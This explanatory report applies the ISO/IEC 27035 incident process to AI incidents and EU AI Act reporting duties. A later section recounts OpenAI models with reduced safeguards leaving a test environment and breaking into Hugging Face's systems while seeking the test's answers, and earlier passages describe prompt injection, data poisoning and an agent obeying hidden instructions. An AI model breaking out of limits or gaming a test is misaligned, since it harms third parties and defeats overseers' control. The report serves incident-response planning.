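# ISO/IEC 27035 security incident management as a model for handling AI incidents

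## What ISO/IEC 27035 is and how its process works

ISO/IEC 27035 is a series of international standards on managing information security incidents, such as a stolen password, a leaked customer file or an attack that knocks a server offline. It covers everything from an organisation's preparations before an incident to the changes it makes afterwards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the series jointly. Subcommittee 27 (SC 27) of their Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1) drafts the standards as part of its work on information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. Organisations that run AI systems need a similar process, although in their case the harm may fall on outsiders.

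The ISO/IEC 27035 series is voluntary guidance, usually worded with "should". A related standard, ISO/IEC 27001, sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and controls through which an organisation manages risks to its information. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27035-1:2023*, a summary from the American standards institute, notes that organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001. Six of the controls in ISO/IEC 27001 concern incidents. An organisation has to plan for incidents, give staff a way to report suspicious events, assess those events, respond according to documented procedures, learn from what happened and collect evidence. ISO/IEC 27002 offers guidance on the controls, and ISO/IEC 27035 adds more detail on those for incidents.

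### Origins and current parts

The series grew out of a technical report, TR 18044, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security incident management* (2004). It had four processes: plan and prepare, use, review, and improve. The "use" process covered detection, assessment and response. ISO/IEC noted that the four processes resembled the "plan, do, check, act" cycle of other management standards. ISO/IEC (2011) replaced the report with a full standard, ISO/IEC 27035:2011, which addressed large and medium-sized organisations and offered smaller ones a basic set of documents and routines. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security incident management — Part 1* (2016) and a new Part 2 then replaced the 2011 standard, dividing the material between them.

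There are now four parts:

- Part 1, on principles and process, is the foundation. The current version is the second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information security incident management — Part 1* (2023).
- Part 2, on planning, is also in its second edition: ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information security incident management — Part 2* (2023). It deals with the incident policy, the classification scale, the report forms, the setting up of teams and the running of exercises, and it returns at the end to learning lessons.
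- Part 3, on response operations, is still in its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information security incident management — Part 3* (2020). It applies only to incidents that involve information and communications technology, so a lost paper file falls outside it.
- Part 4, on coordination, is the newest: ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information security incident management — Part 4* (2024). It takes the same process and works through it for several organisations acting together.

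The parts are not fully aligned, because Part 3 builds on the 2016 edition of Part 1, which has since been revised. Part 3 also supports the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, which has been revised too. The catalogue entry lists Part 3 as a published standard whose review closed on 3 December 2025.

ISO sells the standards and charges 179 Swiss francs for Part 1. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted Part 1 without deviations, as *Information Technology — Information Security Incident Management Part 1* (2023).

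### Events and incidents

The process depends on the distinction between an event and an incident. An information security event is an "occurrence indicating a possible breach of information security or failure of controls". An information security incident is one or more related events that can harm an organisation's assets or compromise its operations. Many events turn out not to be incidents.

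Suppose a company's monitoring software flags a 3 a.m. login to a payroll clerk's account from a country where the company has no staff. The login is an event. It is a false alarm if the clerk was checking a payslip while on holiday there, but an incident if someone else used the account to copy employees' bank details.

Some cases between those two are harder to classify, such as someone trying forty passwords on the clerk's account and getting none right. The definition covers events that "can" harm the organisation, so actual damage is not necessary, and Part 1's examples of unauthorised access include mere attempts, such as trying to retrieve a password file. But the drafters also stress that not every event counts as an incident. The 2004 report required "a significant probability of compromising business operations", a threshold the 2023 definition doesn't have. Each organisation sets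 its own criteria in advance, so two companies with identical login records could reach different answers while both following the standard. This matters little within one company, but it makes comparing or adding up incidents across companies awkward.

### Roles and records

Staff report anything odd to the point of contact, which may be a person, a role or an address. A large organisation may have more than one, for instance one for computer problems and another for physical security. The incident coordinator evaluates the reports, declares an incident if there is one, and directs the response. One or more incident response teams carry out the response procedures, look for the root cause and report back to the coordinator. The incident management team oversees them and leads the whole effort across the life of an incident, including preparation beforehand and learning afterwards. Its head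 may be called the incident manager. The 2023 edition was the first to define the management team and the coordinator.

Bureau of Indian Standards also set out four kinds of record:

- The event report contains the date and time of detection, the name of the informant (which the organisation can keep confidential) and the facts needed to decide whether the event is an incident.
- The incident management log is a running list of actions and decisions, each with its date and time.
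- The incident report draws all of this together. Organisations should prepare a template for it so that nobody forgets anything essential.
- The incident register is the central file. It gives the management team an overview of incidents, their status and any follow-up.

Information about events and vulnerabilities also goes into the incident register during the detection phase, before anyone has decided whether an incident exists.

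### The five phases

An organisation makes many of the important decisions in the first phase, plan and prepare, before anything has gone wrong. It starts from its risk assessment and lists the events and incidents it wants to be able to control. The incident management team prepares the response plan, and top management approves the process. They have to settle the categories of incident, the procedure for declaring one, the contact lists and the report format. They also agree when to hand a case to the police, for example when a breach of company policy turns out to be fraud.

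The plan should include a response time derived from the organisation's recovery time objective, the period within which it needs a disrupted service back, and should allow for the delay before the response can begin. If the payroll system has to be running again within eight hours, and detection, reporting and assessment usually take two, the responders have at most six hours. The phase ends with a test of the plan because, according to Part 2, there can be a large gap between having a plan for an incident and being ready for one.

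The second phase, detect and report, can begin with an alert from monitoring software or with the clerk ringing the IT desk in the morning because the password no longer works. The organisation also watches outside sources, such as news of new attack methods. Event reports go to the point of contact. Because technical faults may go to one department and privacy breaches to another, the organisation needs a procedure that brings all the reports to the incident coordinator. It does not yet classify any event as an incident at this stage. Part 1 also notes that the person who notices a problem is not always the one who suffers from it, and gives the example of a neighbour who spots a house fire.

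Detection by people depends on their willingness to speak up, so Part 1 recommends "no-fault" reporting. Nobody attaches blame to a report at first, but sanctions may follow if an investigation finds an intentional violation, or repeated misconduct or negligence. For example, a clerk who gave away a password to a convincing fake email could report it without fear of punishment, but one who sold the password could still face sanctions.

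In the third phase, assess and decide, the coordinator compares the event report with the criteria from the first phase and classifies the event as a false alarm, a possible incident or a confirmed incident. An event that needs attention but isn't an emergency generally goes through normal business processes and may need only a password reset. When the coordinator declares an incident, they immediately call in the right response team, give the case a priority and start a countdown for the response. Under the standard, the coordinator should therefore decide quickly, using decision tables prepared in advance. The response team can check afterwards whether the coordinator was right to declare an incident. The decision is recorded even if nothing was wrong.

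The response teams take over in the fourth phase, respond. Part 3 divides their work into containment, eradication and recovery. In the payroll case, containment might mean locking the account and ending the intruder's session, eradication removing whatever let the intruder in, and recovery giving the clerk a clean computer and a new password. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27035-1*, an independent commentary last updated in February 2026, describes the choice between getting back to business quickly and collecting forensic evidence even if that delays the solution. Wiping the clerk's laptop would be quick but would destroy evidence that a court might later need.

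Meanwhile, the coordinator watches the countdown, stays in touch with the affected department and decides with it whether the problem is solved. New facts may change the original assessment and raise or lower the priority. If the teams find more victims, inside or outside the organisation, the coordinator informs management and the people authorised to speak to outsiders, such as the press service or the data protection officer. The teams log each action. The coordinator then writes the incident report, which covers the problem, its cause if known, its seriousness and proposals for improvement.

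The last phase, learn lessons, starts once the incident is over. The incident report is the main input, and a change management team decides what to change. After the payroll theft, that team might require a second proof of identity for every login to the payroll system, the security monitoring team might write a new alert rule, and the training team might add the case to its next course. The organisation also reviews its risk assessment, its incident plan and the performance of the response team. It may share its findings with a trusted community "if the organization so wishes".

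ISO27001security argues that organisations should also learn systematically from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and it recommends aviation's no-blame approach as an example. This criticism of the standard is largely fair. The register includes events, so it may well record a near miss, but the learning phase covers incidents and the vulnerabilities and threats connected with them. An organisation could follow that phase closely and never re-examine an attack that failed by luck. ISO27001security also complains that the standard's language is almost entirely about IT. This is truer of Part 3 than of Part 1, where the examples include fire, flood and stolen paper documents.

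Part 1 sets no fixed deadlines in hours or days for handling incidents. Organisations should detect and respond to incidents as soon as possible and report them without unnecessary delay. Each organisation chooses its own time frames for escalating a problem and, unless a law sets a deadline, for notifying others.

### The prime objective and the handover to crisis management

Under ISO/IEC 27035, an organisation's prime objective is to avoid or contain the impacts of incidents so as to minimise direct and indirect damage to its own operations. Business and operational considerations should have a major influence on the more specific aims. One of those aims is for controls to reduce the adverse effects on the organisation "and involved parties", so the process also takes in customers and the public, but its main purpose is to protect the organisation.

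Part 1 addresses the protection of human life through crisis management. When an incident exceeds the coordinator's authority or the time available, Part 1 calls for responsibility to be transferred swiftly to crisis management, which works with the organisation's business continuity and disaster recovery plans. Its broader aims also include keeping everyday activity going and protecting property and the natural environment as far as possible. The coordinator stays informed during the crisis and afterwards takes the incident back to finish resolving it.

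The response team escalates when an incident is not under control, or when it "will result in severe adverse impact to the organization". The second condition refers to the organisation's own losses, even though it triggers the part of the system that puts human life first. This hardly matters in a ransomware attack on a hospital, which harms both the patients and the hospital. But an incident that badly hurts outsiders while the organisation's computers run normally would not clearly meet the second condition. Whether the team escalated it would then depend largely on how the organisation had understood "under control" when it wrote its plan.

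### Comparison with NIST SP 800-61

The closest American counterpart is Special Publication 800-61 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is free, and organisations outside government may choose to use it. Its 2012 edition had a cycle of four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. These are easy to match to the ISO/IEC phases. The main difference is that ISO/IEC 27035 has a separate phase for deciding whether an event is an incident.

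The third revision moved away from that cycle. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) organises incident response under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, among other things, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 most incidents were rare and narrow in scope, and an organisation usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until it ends may come too late. Improvement therefore runs alongside all six functions. ISO/IEC 27035 also describes incident management as iterative, but it places the learning phase after the incident.

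Nelson and colleagues also left out detailed instructions for responders, reasoning that these change too often for a single static publication. ISO/IEC 27035 still devotes a whole part, now six years old, to response operations. The two also define "event" differently. NIST's definition covers any observable occurrence involving computing assets, including a payroll clerk's ordinary login. ISO/IEC 27035 would not count that login as an event, because nothing about it suggests a breach.

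## Applying the process to incidents caused by AI systems

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incident management, on the premise that AI systems are now both targets and sources of risk. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), by two NIST staff members, proposes a category for each. The first, attacks on AI systems, covers events that, without lawful authority, threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of information on it. Examples include stealing a model, tampering with its training data (data poisoning) and planting instructions in text that the model will read (prompt injection). The second, misuse and malfunction, covers harm from an AI system whose security has not been compromised. For example, a criminal might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or a chatbot might encourage a user's delusions.

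### Which AI incidents fit the definition

Attacks on AI systems fit ISO/IEC 27035 easily. Data poisoning breaches integrity, model theft breaches confidentiality, and both harm the organisation that owns the model.

Misuse and malfunction of AI systems often don't fit the standard's definitions of an event and an incident. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to decide which patients to call back first, and after an update the model places older patients too far down the list. Nobody has broken in, no data has leaked and the servers are running normally. Nothing suggests a breach of information security, so the standard may not count this as an event. The harm also falls on the patients, not on the hospital's own assets or operations.

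The hospital could stretch the definitions by calling the faulty list a compromise of its operations, or by describing its testing of updates as a control that failed. But another hospital with the same fault might not stretch them.

NIST's categories also leave some cases unclear. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack but list using a model's outputs to train an uncensored copy as misuse. They also suggest that guidance on misuse and malfunction might concentrate on national security and public safety. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants could then fall outside both projects NIST plans.

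### Three adaptations and the guides they cite

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a conceptual guide for organisations that run AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, published a more practical handbook for security teams, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Raju and Ravindran (2025), of the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, designed a national system in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*. An independent ombudsman would oversee it, and a team of analysts would assess reports and follow them up with the company responsible.

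The Japanese guide and the CoSAI handbook both build on the third revision of NIST SP 800-61 but keep the four stages of the 2012 edition. The Japanese guide's reference list does not include ISO/IEC 27035. Raju and Ravindran cite ISO/IEC 27035-1:2023, along with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but mainly as an example of a process that is inadequate for AI. They borrow from the 2012 edition of NIST SP 800-61 to rate the impact of an incident. Raunak and Cihon's list of existing resources for the workshop included NIST SP 800-61 and a draft ISO standard on reporting AI incidents, but not ISO/IEC 27035.

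Raju and Ravindran argue that traditional frameworks assume a system either works or has failed, measure impact in technical terms and leave the solution to IT staff. This is only partly true of ISO/IEC 27035, which lets the coordinator record a "possible" incident and involves the press service and the data protection officer. Raju and Ravindran propose six steps: identification, reporting, assessment, publication and notification, response, and resolution. Apart from publication, these are close to the ISO/IEC phases. Their criticism is more convincing about the criteria for judging harm and the expertise of the people who apply them.

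### Preparing for and detecting harm without an intruder

In the plan and prepare phase, CoSAI recommends listing every model in use, with its owner, data and risks. The organisation should also decide who may deploy a new version and who may take a model offline. The response team should include AI engineers and data scientists. Raju and Ravindran would add ethicists and experts in the relevant field. In the hospital's case, a doctor would have to judge whether the new order of patients was dangerous.

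Detection is harder because most security monitoring looks for signs of an attack, and the hospital's model would produce none. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore uses "observability" as one of its two measures of readiness. Observability is how well an organisation can monitor the basis of an AI system's decisions, its internal state and the flow of data through it. Designers of older software can decide in advance what counts as abnormal because its parts are fairly fixed, but an AI system may draw on different data and outside services each time it handles a request.

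CoSAI gives a more concrete list of things to log: the request, the answer, the model version, any documents the model retrieved, any tools it used, and changes in its inputs and outputs over time. With such logs, the hospital could compare the positions of older patients before and after the update, but only if somebody thought to check by age. The logs contain sensitive information, so CoSAI calls for privacy controls on them.

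Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. ISO/IEC 27035 relies largely on staff to report problems, but a patient, job applicant or customer may be the first to notice an AI incident. Raju and Ravindran want the public to be able to report incidents through a website or messaging app, in regional languages. Their example is facial recognition that checks the identity of elderly pensioners in rural India. Those users would also need a free telephone line and local helpers, and some would still not know that an AI system was involved.

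The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that staff often first identify an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and discover that AI was involved only when they analyse the cause. The coordinator must therefore be able to reclassify a case without starting again.

### Judging severity before the cause is known

A harmful result may come from the model, data it looked up, a connected service or the way someone used the model. Repeating the request may give a different answer, so investigators cannot always reproduce the fault. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes an imaginary company whose AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships an unauthorised order. The developer says the model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the company that used the agent still doesn't know the cause.

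The coordinator can declare an incident without knowing the cause, but the organisation needs a way to rate harm to outsiders. The measures of severity that Raju and Ravindran propose include the number of people affected, how fast the incident spreads and the number of AI systems involved. They also propose a scale from negligible to catastrophic. For physical harm, an incident with 1 to 99 deaths would be severe, and one with 100 to a million deaths would be catastrophic.

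They say that analysts should set priorities by severity and impact even when evidence is lacking. However, one of their measures of severity is the truthfulness of the report, which is hard to judge without evidence. The scale is also better suited to comparing incidents afterwards than to making a quick decision. On the first morning, the hospital's coordinator will not know how many patients have been harmed. The coordinator urgently needs to consider what could happen if the model keeps running, and the standard's definition of an incident allows this.

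Another problem with CoSAI's assessment stage is that responders first confirm that they are dealing with a security incident, even though CoSAI's own list of AI incidents includes bias and declining accuracy. A team that followed this step literally would close the hospital's case because it isn't a security incident.

### Containing a shared model

Containment traditionally means isolating a computer, an account or a network, but a single AI model may support many services in many organisations. The hospital can stop using the model and ask nurses to draw up the list, but if fifty other hospitals use it too, only the supplier can withdraw it everywhere.

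CoSAI makes providers responsible for the soundness of the model, its standard safeguards and the infrastructure it runs on. Organisations that use the model are responsible for the filters in their own applications and for detecting incidents. The party most likely to notice the harm is therefore often unable to correct its source. CoSAI recommends that contracts define each party's role in an incident. The hospital's contract would need to specify whom to call at the supplier and how soon the supplier must act.

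The Japan AI Safety Institute's second measure is "controllability", the degree to which an organisation can limit the effects of an AI system's autonomous behaviour. Without this control, an organisation may see a problem but be unable to stop the harm, and if it has control but cannot see the cause, it tends to shut down too much. The institute recommends containing the smallest possible part, for example by cutting off one outside service or switching to another model. Nimura (2026), who presented the approach at the NIST workshop, also proposed in *AI-IRS* that people take over the work of the part that has stopped.

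Stopping only the faulty part of a system is sensible if the responders know which part is faulty, but early in an AI incident they often don't. The institute's main argument for selective shutdown is that it protects business operations. When outsiders are in danger and the cause is unclear, stopping the whole system and restoring it piece by piece will usually be safer. An exception is a system whose shutdown would itself endanger people, such as one that dispatches ambulances.

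The institute would eventually like another AI system to infer the cause and choose the smallest effective containment measure. This might be faster than a human team, but it would add a second system that could be wrong. CoSAI warns that attackers can also target AI tools used in investigations, and suggests running these tools in an isolated environment.

Before changing anything, responders should keep copies of the model, its instructions, the users' requests and the original answers. This matters more than in most security incidents because the same request may not produce the same answer again.

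### Restoring a system with a fault in its training

After a conventional attack, an organisation can often restore a clean backup. An earlier version of an AI model works as a clean backup only if it lacks the fault. The hospital could return to the version it used before the update if that version ranked older patients properly. If every version had the same fault, the supplier would have to retrain the model or limit what it could do.

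CoSAI recommends removing bad data, retraining from a trusted starting point and testing the model for robustness and bias before it returns to service. The organisation should then restore the service in stages and monitor it more closely. These steps are easiest after a poisoning attack, because investigators can look for the data that the attacker added. After a malfunction, there may be no single piece of bad data to remove. Someone also has to decide how much improvement is enough, and a model that passes its tests may still behave badly in situations they did not cover.

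For the learn lessons phase, CoSAI suggests a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The organisation can use the findings to change its procedures and train later models. A hospital that buys its model cannot retrain it, so it would have to pass its findings to the supplier.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested that the models were focused on solving the test and were looking for its answers at Hugging Face.

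OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates of its decisions. The table matches the main steps to the phases of ISO/IEC 27035.

| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI receives an alert and traces it to a test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. | Detect and report; assess and decide |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs. | Detect and report; assess and decide; respond |
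| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. | Respond (recovery) |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's systems. | None at OpenAI, which has not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, having detected and contained it. | Respond (communication) |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a further alert, investigates and begins stopping the tests. | Detect and report; assess and decide; respond |
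| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link with the Hugging Face intrusion. | Assess and decide (revised) |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. | Respond (communication) |

Detection worked on 27 June, but assessment failed. The responders knew the activity came from a test of hacking ability, where suspicious activity may have seemed normal. They still needed to ask whether the models were staying within the test's limits. ISO/IEC 27035 would have supported treating the alert as more than a false alarm, because under the standard a possible failure of controls is an event, whoever causes it. But OpenAI would have set its own criteria, so following the standard would not have guaranteed a different decision.

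On 5 July OpenAI declared an incident but assessed it too narrowly. It dealt with the compromise of an internal system and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognise the significance of some of the models' activity at the time. Repairing the system did not change how the models behaved, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

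OpenAI also took several days to recognise its part in the intrusion. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July. It realised it was involved only on 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) wrote that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them responsibly was in doubt.

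For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary security incident because an intruder had entered its systems and gained access to internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes familiar measures: closing the point of entry, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials, bringing in forensic specialists and reporting the attack to law enforcement. The company knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it didn't need to know whose system it was in order to respond.

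Hugging Face advises other organisations to have an open AI model ready to run on their own computers before an incident, which is a new lesson for preparation. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used an open model on its own computers.

For OpenAI, the same event was a model malfunction with no outside attacker to remove, and the main victim was another company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

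OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, a research prototype that it had never meant to release. Withdrawing a model that the public already used would have been much harder. OpenAI also asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

OpenAI plans four changes to its incident response, all of which concern misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Each has a counterpart in the plan and prepare phase of ISO/IEC 27035:

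- Severity levels, like the standard's categories and criteria, will determine which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each requires.
- An escalation procedure, similar to the standard's reporting procedure, will cover misaligned behaviour that employees or monitoring tools detect.
- OpenAI will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part, much as the standard's roles and contact lists do.
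- OpenAI will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The closest counterpart is the standard's procedure for declaring an incident.

The last change is most relevant to 27 June and 7 July, when the important decisions were whether to stop the tests and whether to restart them. The severity levels also cover danger to outsiders more clearly than the standard's escalation rule does. OpenAI lists getting around a third party's security controls as one possible reason to escalate, so staff could escalate a danger to another company even if OpenAI's own operations were unharmed.

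## Legal duties to report serious AI incidents

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 27035 decides for itself what counts as an incident, which outsiders to tell and how soon. A legal duty to report instead sets the threshold of harm, the authority that receives the report and the deadline. Such duties are new for AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI systems by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

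### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU's rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
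- serious harm to property or the environment.

None of these requires a security breach. The hospital model that placed older patients too far down the callback list might not be an event under ISO/IEC 27035, but it could cause a serious incident under the AI Act if a patient became gravely ill while waiting. But the standard covers events that "can" cause harm, whereas the Act's definition requires harm to have happened, so an attack that failed by luck could be an incident under the standard without being a serious incident under the Act.

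The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the definition of a serious incident broadly in some places and narrowly in others. A malfunction may be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. The malfunction counts as causing a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a person made the final decision. In one example, a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so the doctor misses an illness. Serious harm to health includes anything that puts a person in hospital or prolongs a stay there. But the Commission would exclude incidents that result from unexpected errors by users, which could let a supplier blame the hospital.

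For fundamental rights, the Commission would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Act does not use the word "serious" for this harm. The Commission argues that without the limit, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. However, a single unfair rejection would not have to be reported, even though it may be the first sign of a wider fault.

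### Who reports to whom

The first route, under Article 73, is for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop these systems and supply them under their own names. High-risk systems are those in uses that the Act regulates strictly, such as hiring or medical devices. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the member state where the incident occurred. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that these may include a recall or withdrawal from the market. An authority could therefore act on a faulty model used in fifty hospitals even if the supplier does not.

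Some serious incident reports go instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that recent amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems within very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office receives the reports on those systems.

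Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the hospital's callback model were a medical device, its supplier might have to report the disadvantage to older patients under the AI Act and the injuries under medical device law. A similar limit applies to some other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties.

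The second route, under Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act sets no deadline in days for this second route, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Although the Code is voluntary, the Commission accepts it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

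### Deadlines and first reports

The table compares the maximum reporting periods in the official text of the European Commission's *Article 73* with those act legal lists for the Code.

| Type of harm | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
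| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. In the Commission's view, the two-day deadline applies only if the breach is also a serious incident.

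Under Article 73, the provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the harm or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The periods in the table are maximums, and they run from the day the provider learns of the serious incident or, "where applicable", the day the deployer does. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as the hospital. The article does not explain when the deployer's knowledge counts, so a cautious supplier would assume that the period could begin when the hospital learns of the incident. If the hospital then took ten days to tell the supplier, the supplier would have five days left to report a serious injury.

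ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's 15-day reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The period could therefore start weeks after the company learned of the harm.

Providers do not need to finish their investigation within these periods, because Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. For example, if nobody can tell after two days whether damage to a power network is irreversible, the Commission still expects a first report. Under the Code, the first report covers the basic facts and the company's response, as far as it knows them. The root cause analysis can come later. The company sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

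### Whether Article 73 already applies

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), published on 26 September, set a 7 November deadline for comments and gave August 2026 as the date from which the rules would apply. The guidance still appears to be a draft in December 2026, so its examples are useful for planning, but the final version may differ.

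The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, does not seem to change the date for Article 73. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes this as a change to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

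This may make little difference in practice. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and until they apply, it is unclear which providers Article 73 binds. The supplier of a hiring tool would be wise to prepare a reporting procedure now, but probably won't have to use it until December 2027. Article 55 is more urgent, because the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

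### Fitting the duties into the ISO/IEC 27035 phases

Much of the preparation belongs in the plan and prepare phase. A provider can add the legal thresholds to its decision tables, the authorities to its contact lists and the official template to its report forms. Its contracts can also require customers to pass on signs of serious harm within a day or two.

The Code calls for wider incident detection than ISO/IEC 27035, which relies largely on staff. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the Code must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents.

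Providers have to start keeping records before anyone knows that an incident is serious. According to act legal, the Commission reasons that relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns what has happened. The standard's incident log and register would help with this, but the Code also requires a company to keep its documentation for at least five years.

In the assess and decide phase, the coordinator needs to decide separately whether the incident must be reported by law. A stolen payroll password may be serious for the company but not reportable under the AI Act. The decision can also change during the response. If a patient's condition worsens a week after the hospital finds the fault, the coordinator has to check the case against the legal threshold again.

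The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This resembles the "no-fault" reporting that ISO/IEC 27035 recommends for staff, but act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Staff who report to their coordinator do not risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whereas a company that reports an incident might. A company can also be fined that much for failing to report.

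### Changing the system before informing the authorities

Article 73(6) is harder to combine with ordinary incident response. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes. This can conflict with ISO/IEC 27035 practice, in which responders try to contain the problem and remove its cause as soon as they can.

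Read literally, the bar covers only investigations, so it would not apply to a supplier that repaired the model by reversing a faulty update to protect patients. The Commission's draft goes further and would require notice of any change that could hamper the assessment of the incident. Its examples include software updates, changes to settings, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

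On that broader reading, the provider of the callback model would have to inform the authority before reversing the update. The hospital could still stop using the model immediately, because stopping doesn't change the model and the prohibition applies to the provider.

The supplier needs to give notice but does not need permission, so the delay can be short. The supplier could save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, send a prepared notice, and reverse the update within about an hour. If patients were in immediate danger, even an hour could matter, so the final guidance would be better with an explicit exception for emergency containment.

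Automatic processes may be a greater problem than deliberate repairs, because a system that retrains itself every night or deletes old logs could destroy evidence before anyone recognises the incident as serious. The response plan should therefore include a way to pause these processes. Article 55(1)(c) has no equivalent bar, but the developer of a general-purpose model also needs the evidence for its root cause analysis.

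### Whether the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was reportable

OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether it had to.

One difficulty is that the intrusion injured nobody, and access to a company's internal data does not obviously match any of the four harms in Article 3(49) of the Act. The Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits much better, but the Code is voluntary and cannot add to the Act's list of harms.

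The other difficulty is that the incident happened during an internal test. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) covers models already on the market. cep treats the model as unreleased. But OpenAI's agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, and European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that this model had been released in Europe and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents.

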